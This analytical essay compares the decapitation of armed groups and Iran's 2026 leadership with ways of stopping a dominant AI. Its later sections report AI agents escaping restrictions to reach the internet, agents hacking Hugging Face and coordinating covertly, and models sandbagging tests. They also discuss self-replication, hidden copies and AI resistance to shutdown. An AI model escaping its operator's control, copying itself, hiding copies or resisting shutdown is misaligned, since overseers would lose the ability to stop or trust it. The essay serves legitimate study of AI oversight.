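Replacing a founder may also make compromise easier. In her research on civil wars, Alyssa Prorok found that leaders who share responsibility for starting a war are less willing to compromise, because they fear punishment if they settle for less than victory. Prison may weaken this motive. Öcalan had already been punished, and a settlement was his best chance of better conditions or release. But because he stood to gain personally, his followers have reason to question whose interests he is serving.

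### More parties, more vetoes

David Cunningham's *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) explains why wars with several independent armed parties are harder to settle. Cunningham defines a veto player as a party that can keep the war going by itself if it dislikes the deal. Using data on civil wars since the Second World War, he found that wars with more veto players last considerably longer.

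He gives four reasons. Each additional party has its own demands, so fewer agreements satisfy everyone. Each party also has to guess the strength and intentions of several others, which makes it easier to misjudge what they would accept. Alliances shift during the talks. And a party may hold out to sign last, when the others are desperate to finish and will concede more.

A deal can become much harder to reach when several parties must accept it. Suppose a proposed deal has an 80% chance of being acceptable to any one party. If a single leader can commit the whole movement, the chance of agreement is 80%. If four parties must each accept and they decide independently, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Real parties watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Three acceptances may well persuade the fourth party to accept, but they may also encourage it to hold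 out for more.

Whether a faction that refuses a deal can block peace depends on how much damage it can do alone. Ramírez's followers could still ambush patrols after 1993, but they could not revive the Shining Path's bid for power, and Peru became much safer without their agreement. Basayev, however, had enough fighters in 1999 to help restart a war that his own president did not want. If a leader is removed and his commanders go their own ways, there may be several parties to negotiate with instead of one, any of whom might refuse a deal.

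The rules of a settlement can also give small groups a veto that they could not have won by fighting. Turkey's law protects no one until both the PKK and its affiliated structures have given up all their weapons. Under a strict reading, one unit that keeps its weapons could delay the return of thousands of people who have already obeyed Öcalan.

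## What happens when the target is a state or resembles one?

Price argued that losing a leader hurts terrorist groups partly because the leader has no legal authority to pass on and is afraid to write down procedures for a successor. A state has laws, written procedures, and thousands of officials whose jobs do not depend on one person. Price's theory, like Jordan's account of bureaucracy, implies that a state should usually survive the loss of its leader.

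Governments have rarely used targeted killing against other states, and the best-known examples are hard to interpret, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by WTOP. Libyan rebels captured and killed Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 after NATO intervened, and American forces captured Saddam Hussein after invading Iraq in 2003. Years of violence followed in both countries, but the attackers had broken up each government before they caught its leader. Iran is a better test because American and Israeli strikes killed its leader in 2026 while his government was still in place.

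### The killing of Khamenei and the war

Iran's supreme leader is a cleric with the final say over all matters of state. He commands the regular armed forces and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a paramilitary force with its own missiles and large business holdings. Ali Khamenei had held the post for almost 37 years when strikes killed him on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. Malay Mail's *Iran's top generals wiped out* (2026), an AFP report, names four men who died the same day at a meeting of the Defence Council: the armed forces' chief of staff, the defence minister, the commander of the Guards and the head of the council.

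The table shows what followed. A Reuters report in Chronicle.lu (2026) gives the date of the ceasefire, *Iran Confirms Security Chief Larijani, Paramilitary Commander Soleimani Killed* reports the March deaths, and Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026), a Vietnamese report, gives the history of the blockade.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | A council of three takes over the leader's duties |
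| March 8 | Clerics choose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader |
| March 16–17 | Israeli strikes kill the head of the national security council and the commander of the Basij militia |
| April 7 | Iran and the United States agree to a two-week ceasefire, with Pakistan's help |
| April | The United States begins a blockade of Iranian ports |
| June | The two sides reach a preliminary agreement, and the blockade briefly ends |
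| July 14 | The United States restores the blockade after the agreement breaks down |

Iran kept firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states after Khamenei's death. The April ceasefire did not lead to peace. President Donald Trump declared it over in July while talks continued, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that two major diplomatic efforts had produced only temporary pauses.

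In early December Iran was still obstructing the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil, and the American blockade continued. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that Qatar and Pakistan were trying to restart the talks. Soha adds that Trump no longer considered a deal necessary.

### How a state can outlast its leader

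A succession rule can settle who is in charge before rivals start fighting over it. Under Iran's constitution, when the supreme leader dies, power passes jointly to the president, the head of the judiciary and a jurist from the Guardian Council, which vets election candidates. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, must then choose a permanent successor as soon as possible (Gambrell 2026, *Inside Iran's succession process*). Iran had replaced a supreme leader only once before, in 1989.

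This time the interim council took over within a day, and the Assembly chose Mojtaba Khamenei a week later. He had never held government office, and a father-to-son succession risked angering supporters of a system that had replaced a monarchy. But the Guards pledged him full obedience, according to Bloomberg's *Khamenei’s Son Takes Power in Iran as Trump Downplays Oil Spike* (2026).

Overlapping institutions keep a government working while its top post is empty or weak. In Iran the president runs the ministries, the Supreme National Security Council coordinates defence, and the Guards handle foreign attacks and internal security. Khamenei could overrule any of them, but they did not need his orders for most of their daily work. Jon Alterman, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Associated Press that even dictators rely on networks of supporters, and that these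 institutions had survived the strikes.

Named deputies reduce the time a post stays empty. Reza Talaeinik, the deputy defence minister and a member of the Guards, said in early March that every commander had named successors stretching three ranks down (Reuters, *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line*, The Daily Herald). If each officer had a 30% chance of dying and the deaths were independent, the chance of losing a commander and all three successors would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But one bomb can kill everyone in a room, as the strike on the Defence Council showed, so the successors also have to stay apart.

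Iran can fill senior posts from a larger pool of former officeholders than most clandestine groups have. Israel killed the Guards' commander in 2025, and his replacement, Mohammad Pakpour, died on February 28, 2026. According to *Iran's New War Cabinet Is Really an Old One* (Vatanka, 2026), Ahmad Vahidi then led the force for more than five months before his formal appointment. That August, Iran filled six of its most important military and security posts within 48 hours. One went to Hossein Taeb, who had last run the Basij 17 years earlier.

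Pre-delegated authority gives subordinates permission in advance to act if they lose central command, which covers the time before a successor can take control. The Guards' version is called mosaic defence. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces it to 2005 and describes semi-autonomous regional units that can fight without higher command. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards for the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran, told Reuters that they developed the approach after watching Iraq's forces collapse in 2003. A province under attack was supposed to be able to defend itself and keep the regime in control there.

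### What could commanders do without asking?

Iranian officers seem to have had permission both to defend a province and to fire missiles at another country. Reuters, which interviewed six people with close knowledge of the Guards, reported that the Guards had delegated power far down the ranks before the war and that mid-ranking officers could attack neighbouring states.

Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi gave the most direct official account on March 1, when Al Jazeera asked him about strikes on Gulf countries that had acted as intermediaries for Iran. According to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), he said that an attack on Oman "was not our choice" and that military units were isolated and acting on general instructions they had received in advance. He also boasted about the doctrine in a post quoted by Business Today (2026), claiming that bombing the capital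 had no effect on Iran's ability to fight.

On March 7 President Masoud Pezeshkian went further, saying that the armed forces had "fired at will because their commanders were absent" (Armstrong and Barabas, 2026, *Iran's president apologises for air strikes on Gulf countries*). He was apologizing to Iran's neighbours, so he had an obvious reason to blame a breakdown in command.

*Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, published by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy think tank, rejects this explanation on the grounds that Iran hit several Gulf states within hours and had threatened before the war to turn any conflict into a regional one. That is a good objection to Pezeshkian's claim that the forces fired at will, but a weaker one to Araghchi's, because units following a prewar plan could also have hit several countries at once.

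Neither Araghchi nor Reuters gave the text of the instructions. Their accounts show that commanders had advance authority, but not which targets it covered, how long it lasted or what would end it.

### The difficulty of stopping

A unit that loses contact with headquarters cannot tell whether its superiors are dead, cut off or deliberately silent, so it needs standing orders for that situation. If those orders are to hold fire, an enemy can stop the unit by killing its commanders or jamming its communications. Orders to keep firing prevent this, but the unit's own government may also be unable to stop it, especially once enemy strikes have destroyed the channels that would carry a ceasefire order.

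Iran's interim council decided on March 6 that its forces should stop attacking neighbouring countries unless attacks came from those countries' territory. Gulf countries faced dozens of attacks afterwards, including three attempts to strike a Saudi oilfield the next morning, according to The National (2026). Units may have been acting on earlier instructions, or Iran's leaders may have been in dispute. Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy (2026) report in *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* that the judiciary chief, Gholamhossein Mohseni-Ejei, who was a member of the council, promised more intense attacks on places in the region that the enemy was using.

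The Guards may also have received the order and ignored it. The council formally held all of Khamenei's powers, including command of the armed forces, as the Middle East Institute notes, but in practice the Guards had answered only to him. Facing a conservative backlash, Pezeshkian soon said his apology had been an expression of concern rather than an admission of weakness, according to The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*.

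The April ceasefire is a somewhat better test because Iran's leadership had agreed to it. Missile alerts still sounded in Israel and four Gulf states after the announcement. The fire then seemed to pause, but the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait later reported more attacks, according to *US, Israel and Iran Agree to a 2-Week Ceasefire* (2026). The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) describes drone attacks on Kuwaiti oil facilities, power stations and desalination plants that day. Some units may have been slow to get the order, but neither report establishes why the attacks continued.

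The fighting did pause after that, so the units could still be stopped even though they had been given authority in advance. The Guards' own commander, Vahidi, also had a part in this ceasefire. *Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role* (2026), a Reuters report carried by gCaptain, identifies him as the central figure on the Iranian side, including on the night of the announcement. The March order, by contrast, had come from a council whose authority over the Guards was doubtful.

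Iran also negotiated more slowly. A Pakistani official told Reuters in April that Iran sometimes took two or three days to respond, and that it apparently had no single command structure making decisions. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* reports that by November, six men from the Supreme National Security Council had to agree to the biggest decisions, including those about ending the war. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* explains that the council's decisions also formally need Khamenei's confirmation. He has not appeared in public since his appointment.

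This resembles the problem of several veto players in a civil war, although these six belong to one government and may not be able to fight on alone. Analysts in the Reuters report also attributed the lack of a deal to the gap between what Washington would offer and what the Guards would accept, and doubted that internal divisions were the cause. If they are right, a single leader might have answered more quickly but still refused.

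### Hezbollah and Hamas

Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza resemble states because they have armed forces, social services and governing bodies. Both survived the loss of most of their leaders but became weaker.

Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Abbas Musawi, in 1992. Under his successor, Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah became the most powerful armed group in the region. In September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had given to its members, and ten days later it killed Nasrallah in an air strike. Israel then invaded southern Lebanon, and by the end of the war it had killed nearly all of Nasrallah's deputies.

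Hezbollah chose Naim Qassem as its new leader that October. In November it accepted a ceasefire without one in Gaza, although Nasrallah had insisted on linking the two. It stayed out of the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, but it resumed missile and drone attacks on Israel within days of the start of the 2026 war.

Hezbollah lost its leader in 1992 and grew stronger. When it lost its leader again in 2024, it also lost fighters, rockets and, after the Syrian government fell that December, its main supply route from Iran. Comparing the two years can't show whether killing a leader does little unless the attacker also destroys much of the organization, because Hezbollah also lost far more senior people in 2024, and the effect of losing a whole generation of leaders can't be separated from the effect of everything else.

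Hamas has lost nearly all the planners of its October 7, 2023 attack on Israel. In March 2026 the Associated Press reported that Hamas still controlled half of Gaza and had not disarmed. By early December Israel had approved an initial deployment of foreign troops, whose role would include helping collect Hamas's weapons. Israel had not yet approved the entry of a committee of technocrats to govern in Hamas's place, according to The Times of Israel.

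Hamas's loss of territory is easier to explain than its loss of skill or control. Israeli ground forces took the land and would have done so whether or not particular commanders were alive. Those commanders' deaths may have weakened the defence, but no one knows by how much.

In Iran, too, a fall in missile fire could come from destroyed launchers and frightened crews as well as from the loss of commanders. By March 24, Israel said it had struck ballistic missile sites more than 600 times, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Israeli military intelligence also described absenteeism in missile units, with soldiers refusing to go to launch sites for fear of air strikes.

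An unnamed Israeli intelligence official was more specific, telling the Associated Press that the killings had reduced political leaders' ability to make decisions and issue orders to the military. The claim is plausible and fits the slow replies to mediators, but it comes from the side that carried out the strikes. Claims about Iran's remaining strength also come from interested parties. In late November, Trump said Iran had no military left, while a spokesman for the Guards said they had enough equipment and trained personnel for more fighting, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*. Iran could at least still disrupt the Strait of Hormuz.

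### Did the strikes on Iran fail?

The killings of Iran's leaders failed if the test is whether the Islamic Republic fell. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said they would weaken the government so that Iranians could overthrow it. The Associated Press saw no sign of an uprising in March, and Reuters saw no sign of a split nearly nine weeks into the war. After six months, Fortune (2026) described a leadership that had come together around a hard core of generals and clerics.

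Trump had at times hoped for a more moderate leader from inside the system. But Mojtaba Khamenei had a reputation for being even less willing to compromise than his father, and he vowed to avenge him. This fits Pape's argument from the Chechen case that a dead leader's successors have to show defiance.

Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, told the Associated Press that there may not have been regime change, but there was "change in regime", because different people now hold power. They also exercise it differently. Ali Khamenei gave orders and settled disputes. His son mostly endorses what the generals have agreed, according to people familiar with the government's deliberations who spoke to Reuters.

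The clergy has less influence without Khamenei. His office had a staff of 44,000, and appointments to ministries, the courts and the state broadcaster needed its approval. An academic in Tehran joked that Israel had done Iranians a favour by ending the wait for Khamenei's approval. According to the Hindustan Times article, the government can now act more freely and has appointed the first intelligence minister in decades who is not a cleric.

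But the leadership has changed less than one might expect from the number of deaths. Vatanka points out that the August appointments brought back familiar figures, and the Guards already had a central role before the war. The strikes may have sped up a shift towards the Guards more than they started it.

It is also unclear whether the change made Iran easier to deal with. Trump said in June that a very rational "third set" of leaders had replaced two earlier sets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). On November 9 Pezeshkian said Mojtaba Khamenei had told officials to seek a negotiated end to the standoff. Yet the June agreement had already collapsed, and Iran still demanded an end to the blockade and sanctions before it would reopen the strait.

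Nobody can observe how the 2026 war would have gone if Ali Khamenei had lived. Jones and Olken could compare many successful assassinations of national leaders with failed ones, but Iran is a single case with no comparable failed attempt. The closest comparison is the June 2025 war, when Israel killed the Guards' commander and several of their branch heads but not Khamenei, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. In 2026 he died on the first day, and the first ceasefire came more than five weeks later.

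That difference might mean that his death prolonged the war by removing the one man everybody had to obey. But in 2026 the attackers also spoke of bringing down the government, which gave any Iranian leader a strong reason to keep fighting. Mojtaba Khamenei has also had little time to establish his authority, and he has spent most of that time in hiding. If he returns to public life and starts overruling the generals, the loss of a final decision-maker will look like a temporary effect of the war. If he dies, Iran will have to repeat the succession with the Guards far more powerful than they were in February.

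## Would a single dominant AI have one point at which it could be stopped?

Anyone trying to stop a dominant AI by removing its leader would first have to work out which part of it counts as the leader. An AI has no body to capture, and copies of it may be running in several countries at once.

A model's weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. An instance is one running copy of the model, and a company may run thousands of instances from the same weights. The operator is the company or person who controls the computers and accounts on which the AI runs. A point of intervention is a place where one action would stop the whole system.

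In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory, and prevent any threat to its own existence. A worldwide dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten.

If a unipolar AI is a singleton in this full sense, the claim that people could stop it at one point is false by definition. The claim can apply only to an AI that is dominant but not yet secure against people who might switch it off. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be permanently stable once it forms, so there may be only one period when it could be stopped this way. That would make the case for acting early even stronger than it is against terrorist groups.

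Bostrom also writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It might be a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everybody helps enforce. A single highest authority can therefore exist that can't be stopped by raiding one building or arresting one person.

### What would count as the head?

At least four parts of an AI system could be the equivalent of an organization's leader. Removing one would stop the AI only if that part were both important and hard to replace, the two conditions Price gives.

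| Possible head | What its loss would stop | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | New instances | Another copy of the file |
| Computers | The instances running on them | Other suitable computers |
| Operator's authority | Permitted use of the computers and accounts | A new owner, or nothing |
| Coordinating instance | Direction of the other instances | A new instance with the same records |

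A coordinating instance, which gives the others their tasks and collects the results, looks most like a human leader. It is also the easiest of the four to replace, because the operator can start another from the same weights and give it the old one's records. Stopping it would interrupt the work only until the replacement is running.

The AI could not run without its weights, but deleting one copy of them would achieve little if a backup existed. Even deleting every stored copy would not stop the instances already running, because each has loaded the weights into its computer's memory.

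Computers come closer to meeting both conditions. The most capable models need large numbers of specialized chips, and nobody can duplicate a data centre the way they duplicate a file. But if the operator has spare capacity elsewhere, losing one site may only slow the AI down.

The operator's authority is the best candidate for a single stopping point, because one decision can reach every computer and account the company controls. But it differs from a human leader's authority, because killing or arresting the operator's chief executive would leave the instances running. Stopping them takes an instruction from the operator, so people who want to stop the AI need the operator alive and willing to cooperate, much as Turkey needed Öcalan.

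A company or government that dominated others through its AI would control the simplest means of stopping the AI and have the least reason to use it. Outsiders would then have to rely on the law or on physical control of the computers.

### A successor that is an exact copy

Human successors vary in skill and in how readily the organization's members accept them, but a new AI instance started from the same weights has the same abilities as the one it replaces and needs no further training.

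The new instance still lacks whatever the old one learned after it started, unless somebody kept a record. It may also lack access to the old one's accounts or the trust of the people who dealt with it. An AI system that stores its instructions and results where any instance can read them avoids much of this loss. In this respect it resembles an institutionalized organization, and its records would be just as useful to investigators.

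Exact copies also have a disadvantage, because they share weaknesses that would differ between people. A flaw that lets someone stop one instance will often let them stop the others. Replacing an instance with a copy is unlikely to bring in a more moderate leader, which is one of the hopes behind decapitation. A copy given the same instructions and records would probably behave much like the instance it replaced, whereas Abu Umar al-Baghdadi ran his movement differently from al-Zarqawi.

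Designing a better successor is riskier for an AI than copying itself. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI*, a forum post, considers an AI whose goals differ from those of its developers. To ensure that a new model shared its goals, the AI would have to secretly solve the same problem its developers had failed to solve. If it judged this too dangerous, it might try to preserve itself instead. The argument is speculative, but it gives a reason to expect copies rather than improved successors while the problem remains unsolved.

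### One operator with one site or many

The simplest case is an AI that runs only in its operator's own data centres. The operator's managers can stop every instance, and if they refuse, the authorities know where the computers are and can cut off the electricity.

Spreading the instances over many sites protects them against a fire, a power cut or a raid on one building, but it offers little protection against the operator, whose instructions reach every site. Authority over the computers still forms a star network, with the operator at the center, however widely the computers are distributed.

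The clearest example so far came in June 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic withdrew two models. It had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer restrictions and was available only to vetted users. According to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an American government order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* explains that the company had no practical way to check the nationality of millions of users at once, so it cut off everyone.

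The government allowed 90 minutes for this, according to *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, on the Russian site The Geek. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported the suspension about seven hours after the order arrived. Sessions running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed. The suspension lasted until July 1, when Fable 5 returned worldwide, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026).

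Amazon, Google and Microsoft had also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, yet a single order to its developer cut off access for everyone. This is good evidence that an AI can run in many places and still be stopped at one point. Happy Mag says access through the cloud services came back gradually.

The order withdrew customers' access but did not destroy the weights, so the model could return within three weeks. New sessions switched to another, slightly less capable Claude model, which could take over the work Fable 5 was doing. There is no indication that Fable 5 did anything to stay online. The episode therefore shows that a government can make a law-abiding company switch off a model, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if the model resisted.

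OpenAI, another leading developer, paused its own work in September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The table compares the main interruptions in the second half of 2026 with the Fable 5 order. The details of OpenAI's pause come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, and those of the cancelled release from CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

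| 2026 | What the operator stopped | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to July 1 | Customers' access to Fable 5 | US government |
| September, for 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |
| Announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models, and the start of training for the next one | Anthropic |

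Only the first two interruptions switched off models that people were already using. The others delayed models that the public did not yet have, which is easier because fewer people depend on them.

Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if progress on security was too slow. Smaller research projects continued. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that the company had put off full internal use of one frontier model.

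These decisions were voluntary and limited, and competition affected them. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. In remarks quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. An operator that can stop its AI may therefore decline to because it expects a rival to continue. Amodei has proposed letting a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model, which would give someone other than the operator control over at least that decision.

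An operator also has to notice that something is wrong. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents take hundreds of actions without monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI improved its shutdown systems during the September pause, which suggests that it had not considered them good enough.

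### Copies that no operator controls

Shutting down the original operator's computers would not stop copies of the AI running on computers the operator does not control. This could happen if someone stole the weights, the developer published them, or the AI copied itself without permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a developer cannot repair weaknesses in a published model because it no longer hosts the weights. It cannot switch the model off for the same reason.

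Somebody still owns each of the computers, but the owners may be in different countries, unaware of what is running or unwilling to stop it. People would then have to find and stop each copy separately. Suppose that they have a 95% chance of stopping any one copy and that success with one has no effect on the others. The chance of stopping all *n* copies is

0.95ⁿ

which falls quickly as *n* grows.

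| Copies | All stopped, if each attempt is independent | All stopped, if one order controls them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of stopping all fifty separately, people would need to succeed with each one about 99.9% of the time. Even a 95% success rate would be high for a manhunt, since most of the attempts on insurgent leaders that Johnston counted failed.

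The last column shows why shared control matters. If one operator controls all fifty copies, a single attempt stops either every copy or none. Mixed cases fall in between. If the operator's order has a 90% chance of stopping everything, and people hunt the copies one by one when it fails, the chance of stopping all fifty is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 91%.

Copies outside an operator's control may not be independent either. A single tool that exploits a flaw they share could stop most of them, which would make complete success more likely than 8%. If the tool fails for a reason they also share, it will fail on all fifty. The simple calculation therefore illustrates why the number of copies matters, but it should not be read as a forecast.

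It may also use the wrong test. On average, two or three of the fifty copies would survive on borrowed computers, far from having decisive power. Al-Qaeda, too, has survived in a much weaker state. But an AI might recover faster than al-Qaeda, because copying a file takes much less time than training a recruit. If each survivor becomes *m* copies before the next round of removals, the expected number of copies changes by a factor of 0.05*m* per round, so it shrinks if *m* is below 20 and grows if *m* is above 20. How often people can remove copies therefore matters as much as how thoroughly they do it, as was true in the simulations of police attacks on criminal networks.

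### Can AI models copy themselves?

The best public tests of self-replication are in the AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench. It divides the process into stages, including obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new computers and keeping it running. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

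These tasks were simplified and run in a controlled setting. To copy itself in the real world, an AI would have to complete several of them in a row undetected. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. The models also did worse on the later stages, so the true figure may have been lower. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

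Those results were more than a year old by December 2026, and the institute expected scores to keep rising. Such tests could also be misleading because models can perform below their ability when asked to, although the institute had not caught any doing so deliberately in its own tests. In OpenAI's September incident, a model got past restrictions its operator intended to enforce and reached the internet for a limited time, but that is only a small part of setting up a lasting copy elsewhere. The evidence supports concern about future systems more than a claim that current ones can escape their operators.

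Anthropic's new security measures are partly meant to prevent uncontrolled copies of its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is building computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft. If the measures work, a single order can still stop the AI.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do if prevention failed. He assumed that an AI outside human control had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and threatened catastrophe. He considered three drastic options, including shutting down the internet, because each might have worldwide reach and the United States might be able to carry it out quickly and alone.

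He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread. He also concluded that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably insufficient, and that prevention matters most because no good remedy exists.

The options he studied would also do enormous damage to the people using them. Shutting down the internet might make it harder for the AI's copies to coordinate, but it would not remove them, and governments would have to hunt for them without the internet.

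Vermeer's paper is preliminary and does not show that a dominant AI would be impossible to stop. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and non-technical ones, such as persuading or deterring the AI. He suggests that local measures would probably be better whenever people can identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI with copies spread across the world. His advice about data centres fits the view that an AI in known places is much easier to stop.

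The AI may be difficult to locate. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Until officials know whether they face an AI acting alone, a criminal group or a foreign government, they cannot tell which operator to call or whether any operator could help.

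### Where the comparison with human leaders fails

Some of the usual objections to decapitation apply only weakly to an AI. Switching off an instance leaves no grieving relatives who might seek revenge. The remaining instances might learn from the shutdown what to avoid, but it need not make them angrier or bring them new recruits. An operator also knows far more about its AI than a government usually knows about a terrorist group, because the operator has the accounts, the records and a list of the computers the AI runs on.

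Outside support may matter just as much, however. An AI's equivalent of Hamas's sympathizers would be the people who rely on it for work, income or essential services, and they could oppose a shutdown without admiring the AI. Anthropic complied with the Fable 5 order but publicly objected to the recall of a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", in a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, pointed out that British customers had lost access too, and raised the question of technological independence.

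That disruption was small because other models could do most of the same work. Vermeer imagines an AI closely integrated with important systems. If hospitals, banks and power stations could not operate without it, switching it off might kill people, and the officials with the authority to do so might hesitate too long. People are likely to depend more on an AI that controls more, so dominance could protect an AI even if it had a single off switch in a known place.

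An AI can also stay inactive for longer than a human group. Price's two-year rule for deciding that a group has ended is sensible for people, who age, take other jobs and lose touch. An AI's weights do not change in storage, so somebody could restart it after ten years with the same abilities. Inactivity would therefore not prove that the AI was gone.

### Would an AI order its own instances to stop?

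An operator that controls the computers can turn off the power without the consent of the AI's copies. An order to stop matters when copies are running on computers that nobody can physically reach. Like a human leader's order, it works only if the copies receive, believe and obey it.

A message to stop from a captured AI could look as suspect as Guzmán's letters did, because an instance receiving it cannot easily tell whether it comes from the coordinating instance or from people who have taken over the coordinator's computer. A digital signature would show only that the sender had the right key, which anyone who seized the computer might also have. Instances with standing instructions to carry on if they lose contact, like the Iranian units with pre-delegated authority, might never receive the message.

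Instances of one model would probably respond more alike than human commanders, because they share the same weights. But instances given different tasks and information could still reach different decisions. Developers train models to follow instructions, but this training sometimes fails. KTVU lists several incidents from 2026 in which models got around human instructions. A RAND witness told American lawmakers that an advanced AI could, in an extreme case, resist being turned off, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

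It is also unclear why an AI would give the order. It might do so because its developers had trained it to accept shutdown, in which case the problem largely disappears. If that training had failed, the AI would need something to gain, as Öcalan had. Threatening to switch off one instance gives people little leverage if others can continue its work, so they would have to threaten or offer something that affected the AI's aims as a whole. An AI that already held decisive power would have little reason to bargain over those aims.

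A weaker AI might accept a deal, such as one in which people kept its weights in storage and agreed to pursue some of its aims. It would then face the same commitment problem as the PKK, because once every instance had stopped, none could object if people broke their promise. The AI could also break the deal by ordering its known instances to stop while leaving a copy hidden. Turkey can count the weapons that PKK members hand over, although it cannot be sure how many remain. Inspectors checking an AI's surrender would have to establish that no working copy was left on any computer or storage device in the world.

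## Would a population of many AIs lack such a point?

"Many AIs" can mean many instances of one model, many different models, many operators, or many AIs with independent goals. Only some of these remove the single point of intervention.

| What there are many of | Can one action stop them all? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | Yes, if one operator runs them | Losing one instance matters little |
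| Models | Yes, if one operator runs them | A flaw in one model may not affect the others |
| Operators | Only if the action reaches every operator | Each operator can stop only its own AIs |
| Independent goals | It depends on who runs them | No AI can make promises for the rest |

If thieves stole the weights of one model and ran copies on a thousand computers around the world, the copies would be hard to stop, but they might share an aim and accept the same deal. A company whose AIs work for millions of customers with conflicting interests could switch them all off, but none of those AIs could speak for the others. The difficulty of stopping a population therefore depends mainly on how many operators it has, while the difficulty of bargaining with it depends more on how many goals it has.

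### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence of how a large group of AIs behaves comes from July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools such as a computer terminal. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had turned off some of their safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of test problems called ExploitGym, and each was supposed to work alone.

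Many of the problems may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On July 8, an agent stuck on one such problem left a request for help in a store of software packages that other agents also used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

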